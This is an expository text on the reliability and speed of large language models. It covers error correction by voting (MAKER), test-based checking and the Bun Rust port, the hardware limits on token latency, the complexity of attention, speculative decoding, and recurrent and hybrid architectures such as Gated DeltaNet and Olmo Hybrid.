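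*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system designed to correct errors as they occur, since a model working alone will almost surely fail after enough steps. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of completing that many moves without an error, a system can average only about one error per 1.5 million moves.

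MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. Each call includes only the information needed for that move, which keeps earlier mistakes from building up in the context. The system discards answers with warning signs, such as excessive length or the wrong format, and repeats the call until one of the remaining answers is *k* votes ahead of any other.

The effect of the voting rule is easy to derive if there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability *p*. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its reverse. This holds for every such pair, and therefore

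$$\frac{P(\text{right answer wins})}{P(\text{wrong answer wins})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

With 99% accuracy per vote and a required lead of *k* = 3 votes, the odds of choosing the right move are 99³ to 1, or about one error in 970,000 moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is then only 34%, but it rises to 99% with *k* = 4. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so the number of votes needed per move rises only slowly with the length of the task, although every vote takes time.

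### When votes agree on the wrong answer

The derivation assumes that votes are independent. A simple majority of three shows what happens when they are not. If each vote errs with probability *e*, the majority errs when two or three votes do:

$$e_3 = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

This reduces an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. Suppose instead that the overall rate is still 1%, but on one step in 1,000 every vote is wrong in the same way. The table shows the chance of completing 1,000 steps in each case.

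| Votes per step | All errors independent | Shared mistake on 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 37% |

No number of votes can push success above 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A differently worded prompt or an outside check might.

Repeated runs of a model often make the same mistakes on METR's tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Voting across runs can help only on the mixed tasks, and only if the right answer gets most of the votes. Zhao reports that across METR's data, all runs of a model on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

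Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting because a known rule determines the next move, the task divides into tiny steps, and software can instantly tell whether two answers match. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies MAKER's votes as random redundancy, not as a logical check that a move is correct. In METR's typical long task, by contrast, an engineer debugging a complex system may find that each fix reveals a new problem, so nobody can list the steps in advance.

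### When checking is cheap

When software can recognise a wrong answer, the system can retry the step instead of voting. Suppose a step has a 1% error rate, a test catches 99% of the errors, and the system retries after each failed test. About 0.01% of steps then contain an undetected error, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from almost zero to 90%.

A computer can run thousands of software tests without human help. Formal proofs can be very hard to find, but a proof checker can verify each line mechanically. Both methods still depend on people specifying the right thing, because a test covers only the cases someone included and a proof guarantees only the statement someone wrote down.

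Checking is hard when the result takes months to appear or when judging it requires as much skill as producing it. Choosing a research direction has both problems. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning also depends on checkable answers, so models tend to get the least training in the work where their mistakes are hardest to catch.

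### Porting Bun to Rust

A large software project from 2026 shows what is possible when work is easy to check. Jarred Sumner created Bun, which runs, builds and tests JavaScript code, and originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and he estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

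*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did most of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. His account is not independent, because Anthropic, which develops Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

He spent about three hours preparing with Claude before it wrote any code. Agents then produced the port over 11 days. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, rather than Zig, so the same tests could automatically check both the old program and the new one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor. The old code also showed the agents what each part had to do.

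For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, looked for problems and had Claude change the process that directed the agents. At one uncaught error per 1,000 lines, a port of this size would have contained more than 500 errors. The project therefore required a system that found and repaired mistakes faster than they accumulated, but not a model that could write half a million lines without a mistake.

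Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since a release on June 17, and that it now starts 10% faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports the claim. Successful use is weaker evidence that the code has no rare faults of the kind that neither the tests nor ordinary users trigger. Most long tasks also start without the working original and ready-made tests that this one had.

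## Latency: where the time goes

Voting, checking and long chains of thought can make a system more accurate, but they all require it to generate more tokens, and each token takes time.

### What to measure

The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. The time per token is the average gap between later tokens. A gap of 20 milliseconds means an output speed of 50 tokens per second, well above the six or so that *Etalon* (2024) estimates for someone reading 250 words a minute. If a system writes *n* tokens without stopping to use tools, the time to a finished task is

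$$T = \text{time to first token} + (n-1)\times\text{time per token}$$

A model that generates tokens faster can still take longer to finish an answer. LMSpeed, a third-party comparison site, lists 86 tokens per second for GPT-5.4 and 45 for Claude Opus 4.6, both older models. But GPT-5.4 took 198 seconds to begin its answer, presumably because it reasoned first, while Opus took 1.3 seconds. At these speeds, a 500-token answer takes 204 seconds from GPT-5.4 and 12 from Opus. GPT-5.4 would finish first only if the answer were longer than about 18,500 tokens.

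Published latency figures are easy to misread. When a provider shows a model's reasoning, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* counts the first reasoning token as the first token, although the user may still wait a long time for the answer. The company therefore also reports the time to the first answer token.

Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second across all users, and a provider can raise it while each user waits longer. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its Intelligence Index in September, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. At a hypothetical 100 tokens per second, Astra would take 4.5 minutes to write its output and Fable would take 13. Price is separate from both latency and throughput. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only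 about 60% more per task because it writes fewer tokens.

### Why reading is fast and writing is slow

A model has the whole prompt from the start, so a graphics processor can process all the prompt's tokens together at each layer, loading the layer's weights from memory once and using them for thousands of tokens. When the model generates text, it cannot start on token 101 until it has chosen token 100. For every new token, the processor must load all the weights that the token uses, and it performs only about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition.

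*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the figures for an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, running a model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each. The chip can do 312 trillion operations per second, enough for about 22,000 tokens. Its memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes per second, and the weights take up 14 gigabytes, so the chip can load them about 145 times a second. At these maximum rates, reading 10,000 tokens would take about half a second and writing 10,000 would take more than a minute. The chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time while it wrote for a single user.

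Faster arithmetic therefore does not help. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the upper limit for a single user as

$$\text{tokens per second} \;\le\; \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of weights}}$$

A phone with a memory bandwidth of 77 gigabytes per second can generate at most 19 tokens per second when running a model with 8 billion parameters of half a byte each.

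### A worked example

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, close to the 104 billion of Kimi K3, and stores each in one byte. Its hardware has a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, about as much as 19 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Each token then takes at least

$$\frac{100\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{64\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 1.6\ \text{milliseconds}$$

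At 640 tokens per second, a model generates text a hundred times as fast as people read, but 50,000 reasoning tokens still take 78 seconds. If a robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, the model has time to generate only 12 tokens per command.

The model must also read the key-value cache for the whole context. If it has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of size 128, and stores each number in two bytes, the cache for one token takes up

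$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes}$$

The first 2 counts the key and the value that each head stores. Together, the keys and values take up 0.33 megabytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than three times the size of the weights. Reading them adds 5.1 milliseconds to each generated token, for a total of 6.7 milliseconds. At that context length, the 50,000 reasoning tokens would take five and a half minutes, and the robot's 20 milliseconds would be enough for two tokens.

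The example leaves out communication. When a model is spread over many chips, the chips have to combine their partial results several times in each layer. *Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2025 NVIDIA study by Davies, Crago and colleagues, assumes three such exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. For 80 layers this adds 0.36 milliseconds to the example's 1.6, an increase of almost a quarter.

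It also gives one user the whole system. Providers usually batch requests, loading the weights once and using them for many users' next tokens. If 32 users have 1,000 tokens of context each, batching slows each user by only about 10%. If they have 100,000 tokens each, their caches add up to more than a terabyte, and the time per token rises from 2.1 milliseconds to 18. Total output is then less than four times that of a single user. The calculation assumes all users need the same weights, but in a mixture-of-experts model they often don't, which makes batching slower. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips running the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 could write 776 tokens per second for one user, or 337,000 per second across many users who each get 28.

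Real systems fall short of the bandwidth limit. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generating text for one user. A cheap L4 chip reached 81% of its limit and an H100 only 27%, so the H100 was about four times as fast as the L4 despite having 11 times the bandwidth. Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the CPU takes to launch each small operation on the GPU. Recording the sequence of operations and replaying it removed that delay, but made the H100 only 1.26 times faster. That closes less than a third of the gap, so most of it must have another cause. At 27% of the limit, the 78 seconds in the example would become almost five minutes.

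### Long prompts and the cost of attention

Attention compares each token with every earlier token, so a prompt of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the computation in the feed-forward steps but quadruples it in attention.

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) proved that whether an algorithm can approximate attention accurately in much less than quadratic time depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. The proof covers vectors whose dimension grows in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. If the numbers stay well below √(log *n*), an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. Once they reach that order of magnitude, no algorithm can do so in time *n*^(2−*q*), for any fixed *q* above zero, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false.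 This conjecture is, roughly, that no method of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is much faster in the worst case than trying every combination of values for its variables.

The proof uses attention to search for the closest match between two lists. One list goes into the queries and the other into the keys, so the attention scores measure how close each pair is. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore find close pairs quickly, which the hypothesis rules out. Real models seem to be on the hard side of the boundary, since Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that the assumption of small numbers rarely holds in practice.

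Alman and Song ruled out fast algorithms only for extremely accurate approximations. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to rough ones. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always outputs ½ is never wrong by more than ½. Under the same hypothesis, no algorithm substantially faster than *n*² can guarantee a smaller error on every input. The result also applies when a model generates text one token at a time. Even after long preparation of the cache, no method can guarantee a useful approximation for each new token without work that grows almost in proportion to the context. The same limit applies to finding the few earlier tokens that receive much of the attention.

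These bounds apply to the worst possible input, and ordinary text may be much easier. They also limit total computation rather than latency, since more chips can share the comparisons. The bounds concern softmax attention, and a model trained with a kind of attention that needs less computation does not have to approximate softmax.

Some developers appear to have made that change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured the time to first token with reasoning switched off. The table gives values from its fitted curves.

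| Model | 50,000-token prompt | 850,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 s | 18.0 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.3 s | 17.4 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.3 s | 15.1 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 s | 27.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 s | 11.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 s | 20.1 s |

The curves for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have a clear quadratic part, which accounts for 7.5 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 seconds at 850,000 tokens. Sonnet's curve is almost straight. A straight line also fits Opus, but its measurements are too noisy to rule out a curve. Opus is slower than GPT-5.6 Sol at both lengths, so linear growth does not guarantee a short wait. In GPT-6.1 Sol the quadratic part is 59% smaller than in GPT-6 Sol, which makes long prompts faster and short ones slower. The times include queue and network delays, and Epoch AI can only infer the architecture of closed models from them.

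### Drafting tokens and checking them together

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by using the large model's ability to process many tokens in parallel. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. In theory, the method does not change the probability of any output.

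If the large model accepts each of *k* drafted tokens with probability *a*, independently of the others, one pass produces on average

$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured acceptance rates of 75% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 81% for a Qwen model with 8 billion. With three drafted tokens, the formula gives 2.7 tokens per pass for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen. But each drafted token took 12.5% as long as a full pass for Llama and about 37.5% for Qwen, whose drafting model was larger relative to it. Counting that time, the speed-up is about 2.0 for Llama and only 1.4 for Qwen. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) likewise warns that the acceptance rate alone cannot predict the time saved.

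The speed-up from speculative decoding shrinks on a busy server. Checking extra tokens adds almost no time while the arithmetic units are idle, but with many users those units are already busy. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a method called EAGLE made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1.73 times faster with one request at a time and 1.21 times faster with 128. In newer measurements from *SpecPilot* (2026), the speed-up for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on an H100 fell from 3.40 times with one request to 1.89 times with 24. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, reproduced this pattern with a simple model of server load.

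More parallel hardware brings diminishing returns even for one user. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, proved that the expected number of tokens per pass, E[*X*], satisfies

$$E[X] \;\le\; \frac{\mu+\mu_{(2)}}{\mu^{2}}\,\ln P + O(1)$$

*P* is the number of tokens the large model can check at once. μ is the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how uncertain the next token is, and μ₍₂₎ is a related measure of spread. With the invented values μ = 1 and μ₍₂₎ = 2, the exact form of the bound allows 12.2 tokens per pass for *P* = 64 and 14.3 for *P* = 128. Doubling *P* again to 256 adds about two more tokens per pass.

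The theorem assumes that drafting takes no time and that uncertainty at one position is independent of the text before it. Pankratov and Alistarh call the second assumption unreasonable for language, but their bound tracked measured speeds on Llama models. The bound limits predictable text much less because its entropy is low. When a model edits code, for example, much of its output repeats the input, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that copying earlier phrases as drafts could beat trained drafting methods.

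### Moving fewer bytes, or moving them faster

Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4 should make text generation almost four times faster when loading weights is the bottleneck, but the actual speedup depends on the software. Chen's L4 took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits, and 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds with three 4-bit programs. The fastest of these came close to the 12 milliseconds an H100 took with the 16-bit model. Rounding to 4 bits can also make a model lose knowledge, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

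Designers can also shrink the cache. The model in the worked example already does this by sharing each key-value head among several query heads. DeepSeek-V3 shrinks it further by storing keys and values in compressed form. Based on the memory totals that Davies and colleagues calculate, each additional user with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 4.3 gigabytes on DeepSeek-V3 and 31.5 on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. A hybrid model that keeps a growing cache in only a quarter of its layers would cut the 5.1 milliseconds in the example to 1.3.

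Sparse attention keeps the cache but reads only the parts that seem relevant. Haverbeck and colleagues proved that no fast method of choosing those parts can be right for every input, so developers rely on patterns in real text. Choosing the parts also takes time. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, report that a faster selection step cut the time per token by up to 17% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with 128,000 tokens of context.

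Faster memory raises the bandwidth limit. Davies and colleagues calculate that systems with the memory used in current accelerators level off at about 750 tokens per second for one user of the large Llama model. More advanced memory would raise the speed to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second at 128,000 tokens of context. Memory built into the processor is the fastest but holds very little. One of their designs reads 117 terabytes per second but holds only 512 megabytes, so the weights in the worked example would fill almost 200 chips. They conclude that 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or a way to generate several tokens at once.

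The fastest models in use are not the most capable. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 first for output speed, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 led on intelligence. *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, from the aggregator LLMBase, lists 1,067 tokens per second for K2 Horizon, an open model that uses 23 billion parameters per token. K2 Horizon scores 30.5 on the Intelligence Index, compared with the 53 that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra. Even at 1,067 tokens per second, generating 50,000 tokens takes 47 seconds.

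### Steps that have to happen in order

Some of this waiting may be unavoidable on any hardware. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems consist of steps that depend on one another, so adding processors is not enough. It compares easy Sudoku puzzles, in which a solver can fill many squares independently, with hard ones, in which each square depends on the others.

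Formally, they call a problem parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of log *n*, and inherently serial otherwise. Two problems thought to be inherently serial are predicting Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to eight simple rules, and predicting the motion of many colliding bodies. Both systems can simulate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting either would be a shortcut for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe no such shortcut exists, but nobody has proved it.

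The hypothesis also covers sequential decisions and mathematical questions, but the evidence there is weaker because the definition concerns the hardest cases. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. Parallel hardware could also save time on an inherently serial problem, for example by reducing a million steps to a thousand. The definition rules out only reductions to a fixed power of log *n* steps for large inputs.

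A transformer can take many more serial steps than a problem requires. Tracking five objects through a million swaps takes only about 20 rounds when neighbouring swaps are combined in pairs, so the problem is parallel by this definition. A model that writes out the order after every swap needs a million steps, which takes 26 minutes at one token per step and 1.6 milliseconds per token. An ordinary processor that does a billion simple steps per second could do the swaps one after another in about a millisecond. Much of the delay therefore disappears when a model can write and run a program, even for truly serial problems. The delay remains when each step requires the model's judgement, as in a long argument or a search through unfamiliar documents.

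### Speech and robots

Most chatbots have no strict deadline. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives typical targets for the first token of half a second to two seconds in chat, but less than 200 milliseconds for voice. People speak more slowly than they read, so once a voice assistant has started answering, the model can easily generate words faster than the assistant speaks them. Starting in time is harder. According to Epoch AI's fitted curves, even the fastest model it tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, takes almost a second to begin answering a 50,000-token prompt with reasoning switched off.

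Latency matters more for a robot than for a chatbot because the robot's surroundings change while it computes. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, robot developers therefore work out what the robot can run in time before building a model that fits, whereas chatbot developers train a model first and then find hardware to run it.

In *I Tried Running Two Robot Foundation Models on a Six-Core Desktop*, Maynard tested SmolVLA, a small model that turns images and instructions into movements, on a computer without a powerful graphics chip. The model took 7.1 seconds to produce 50 actions, which cover only 2.5 seconds of movement, so a robot controlled this way would have to stand still most of the time. This delay reflects a limit of the hardware, not of the model's design.

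In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) make a broader case against transformers in robots, objecting that the models need expensive computing, often outside the robot and connected by radio. A honeybee navigates over several kilometres and gathers food with fewer than a million neurons, all on board. This is good evidence that real-time autonomy does not require enormous models, though bees do not follow spoken instructions. Their commentary includes no measurements of response time, and some robots now run their models on board. According to Tinman Lab's blog, the Helix system for Figure's humanoid robot runs on two small onboard graphics chips and issues 200 control signals per second. The 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example could generate only three tokens in the five milliseconds between signals.

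One solution is to have a large model choose the actions and a small, fast controller compute the movements. Anthropic found that frontier models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance. Speed is probably only part of the reason, since controlling joints is also an unfamiliar skill for a language model.

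Suppose the large model makes a decision every half second and the controller issues 200 commands per second. The model then has time for 320 tokens per decision at 1.6 milliseconds each, and the controller issues 100 commands between decisions. But if a person steps in front of the robot just after the large model receives an image, the model won't respond for almost a second, because it must finish one decision and then make another. The controller must therefore be able to stop the robot by itself.

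## Whether other architectures escape the limits

If the transformer architecture causes a limitation, a different architecture trained on the same data with the same amount of computation should avoid it. Recurrent networks have had the most thorough tests of this kind. They read text one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory called the state.

### A memory that does not grow

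LSTMs are recurrent, but they have to work through training text one token after another, which makes training slow. Newer "linear" recurrent networks, including the state-space model Mamba, use a simpler update that hardware can calculate for many tokens in parallel. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used a version called Gated DeltaNet (GDN), whose state is a matrix S:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t$$

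The term v kᵀ stores a value under a key, and multiplying the state by a query q retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade. The bracket changes what the state already holds under the same key. When β is one half, it erases the old value so that the new one replaces it.

This reduces latency, because each new token takes the same amount of computation after a million tokens as after ten. With a context of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer needs 485 times as much memory as a Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layer of similar size.

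The price is exact recall. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that no model with a fixed-size state can copy random text longer than the state can hold. When the model starts to write the copy, all it has left of the text is the state. If the state can take |S| different values, the model can produce at most |S| different copies. There are Dᴸ possible texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so

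$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold 2,050 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With one more token, the chance of copying the whole sequence correctly is at most about 1 in 42,000.

A transformer avoids this because its cache grows with the text. To copy, it can find where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original and repeat the token that follows. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for this, provided the same short sequence does not occur twice in the original.

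In their experiments, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 characters from a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model needed. The team also gave trained models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both families had trained on the same text, and the Mamba models generally predicted it slightly better, so this is another case in which lower loss did not bring a particular ability.

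The theorem cannot fully explain these results. In a similar test of copying ordinary text, the larger Mamba models had enough room in their state to store the passage but still failed, so part of the problem is what they learned to keep. Recurrent models did well when the researchers gave them the search key before the text, because they could then ignore everything that didn't match. Such a model is therefore more likely to find a phone number if the user asks for it before pasting in the directory.

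### Can a recurrent network track five objects?

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill et al., 2024) proved that common state-space models, including Mamba, stay inside TC⁰, just as a transformer does in a single pass. This limit holds even though these models update a state with every token, which would seem to suit them to following five objects through a series of swaps.

The reason is the matrix that multiplies the old state at each step. In Mamba this matrix is diagonal, so it only rescales each number in the state separately. The product of several diagonal matrices doesn't depend on their order, unlike the result of several swaps. Threshold circuits of constant depth can calculate products of diagonal matrices directly.

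GDN can escape this limit because its matrix can mix the entries of the state. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, the bracket in the formula becomes

$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps two entries. The factor of 2 is essential here, and some popular versions of GDN leave it out. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, models had to track five variables in a short program. GDN remained almost perfect up to 128 updates, while a transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without the factor of 2, GDN scored 22% at 128 updates, when guessing would give 20%.

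The results reversed in a recall test, where the model had to look up one entry in a list of 128 zeros and ones. The transformer was nearly perfect, while GDN scored 68%. Guessing would score 50%.

GDN also has a fixed number of layers, so that alone does not make tracking impossible. Within one GDN layer, hardware can combine the matrices in pairs, then combine the results, as with the swaps earlier, so the depth of the calculation grows slowly with the length of the text. This weakens the idea that any architecture as easy to train in parallel as the transformer must share its limits. GDN can solve some NC¹-complete problems, but without written reasoning it is still far from solving everything in P.

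The newest version of Mamba is also designed to have a more expressive state. *Mamba-3* (2026) uses complex numbers in its state update and reports better language modelling, both alone and combined with attention.

### Combining recurrence with attention

Attention is good at recall and recurrence is good at tracking, so developers now often combine them. Suppose a program stores positions in a long list under the variables a to e, swaps their values many times and then reads the list entry at the position stored in a. To predict the result, a model has to track the swaps and then look up the entry. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and attention can do this at any length. A purely recurrent network with a bounded state cannot, and if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, neither can a transformer that answers in one pass.

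Their larger experiment is the best available test of whether the transformer's design limits it in practice. They trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It closely follows the transformer Olmo 3, but GDN replaces attention in three of every four layers. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer.

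On RULER, a test of long-context skills, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9 at 64,000 tokens. More than half of this gap came from the two models using different methods to extend the context. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer scored higher.

The team also trained smaller models to compare mixtures. The table gives results for those with roughly one billion parameters, though their exact sizes differ. Bits per byte measures prediction error on mathematics, code and question answering, so lower is better.

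| Recurrent part | Share of attention layers | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| None (transformer) | 100% | 0.682 |
| GDN | 50% | 0.674 |
| GDN | 25% | 0.669 |
| GDN | 12.5% | 0.675 |
| GDN | 0% | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 | 25% | 0.698 |
| Mamba-2 | 0% | 0.718 |

Adding recurrence helped only when it was the right kind. Merrill and colleagues argue that Gated DeltaNet (GDN) hybrids learn faster because they can express more computations. One of their own results counts against this explanation, because removing the factor of 2 ruined state tracking but barely changed the scores in the table.

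A transformer needs an estimated 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at one billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. Both estimates are based on the smaller models, and the second extrapolates far beyond the models in the study. The hybrid's advantage appears in the coefficient on training data, while the two architectures' exponents are statistically indistinguishable. A transformer can therefore reach the same loss with more data, so the result shows a difference in data efficiency and is not evidence that transformers stop improving.

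The advantage also shrank in later training. After both models trained on the same kind of reasoning examples, Olmo Hybrid scored 80.5% on MMLU and Olmo 3 scored 74.9%, but the hybrid scored lower on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with 66.2% against 69.6%. The researchers suspect that examples chosen for the transformer did not suit the hybrid.

Hybrids can also have a new reliability problem. Olmo Hybrid's scores fell sharply under some ordinary software settings, probably because rounding errors build up in the state as the model updates it. Storing the state at higher precision largely fixed this. Another remedy, switching off a software optimisation, made the hybrid generate text more slowly than the transformer at most lengths tested.

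*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the probabilities that the two Olmo models assigned to each next token in identical text. The hybrid's advantage was about 60% larger on content words, such as nouns and verbs, than on function words. The advantage almost disappeared when the text repeated an earlier phrase. In controlled tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. These results match the theory reasonably well, although a noun in ordinary text may be hard to predict for many reasons besides tracking.

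Several developers have adopted hybrids. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 GDN layers and 6 attention layers, and a small Falcon model that runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in each of its 36 blocks. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in about three-quarters of its layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that the Ring hybrids had lower loss than pure-attention models trained with the same amount of computation. The larger Ring model has seven linear layers for every attention layer. All these models contain some attention, so their cache still grows with the context, but more slowly.

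### Looped and latent reasoning

A looped transformer passes its output back through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. A related method, Coconut, feeds the vector the model has just computed back in as input, in place of the next token. Researchers call both "latent thought". Both methods add serial computation without writing out words, and a vector can carry far more information than a token, which conveys at most 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000.

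*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which depend on others. A chain of thought performs them one by one, so it needs about as many steps as there are calculations. A latent model can perform all the calculations at the same level together, so it needs only as many loops as there are levels. For example, combining 1,024 swaps in pairs takes 1,023 calculations across ten levels, so a chain of thought needs about 1,023 steps and a latent model needs ten loops.

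Latent thought with about log n loops can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, which is defined like TC⁰ but with circuits whose depth grows as log n. A chain of thought with about log n tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰. This separates the two methods only if TC⁰ and TC¹ differ, which nobody has proved. The theorem also allows a different model for each input length, with larger models for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that loops help with tracking and with finding paths in a graph, using a single set of weights for all input lengths.

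Xu and Sato also trained small models on four tasks. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 operations in order | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding whether a path exists | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating arithmetic | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

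Loops usually needed far fewer iterations than chains of thought, but the longest chains did better on two of the four tasks. Each loop also takes more computation than writing a token, because it recalculates every position in the input. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still comparable, since writing tokens leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. That argument is weaker for long prompts, which give those units much more to do in each loop.

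Chain of thought has the advantage of randomness. Because software picks tokens at random, a model can use them to run random trials, for example to estimate how many ways there are to colour a map. Latent thought is deterministic until it produces an output token. Xu and Sato proved that chain of thought can efficiently approximate the answers to some counting problems that latent thought cannot, assuming that doing so requires randomness. A latent model supplied with random numbers should be able to share this advantage, since it doesn't depend on using words.

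Latent reasoning also leaves no written record of its steps. A person or a program can check each line of a chain of thought, although the lines may not reflect everything that influenced the answer. MAKER, for instance, could vote on each move in the Tower of Hanoi only because software could read and compare the moves.

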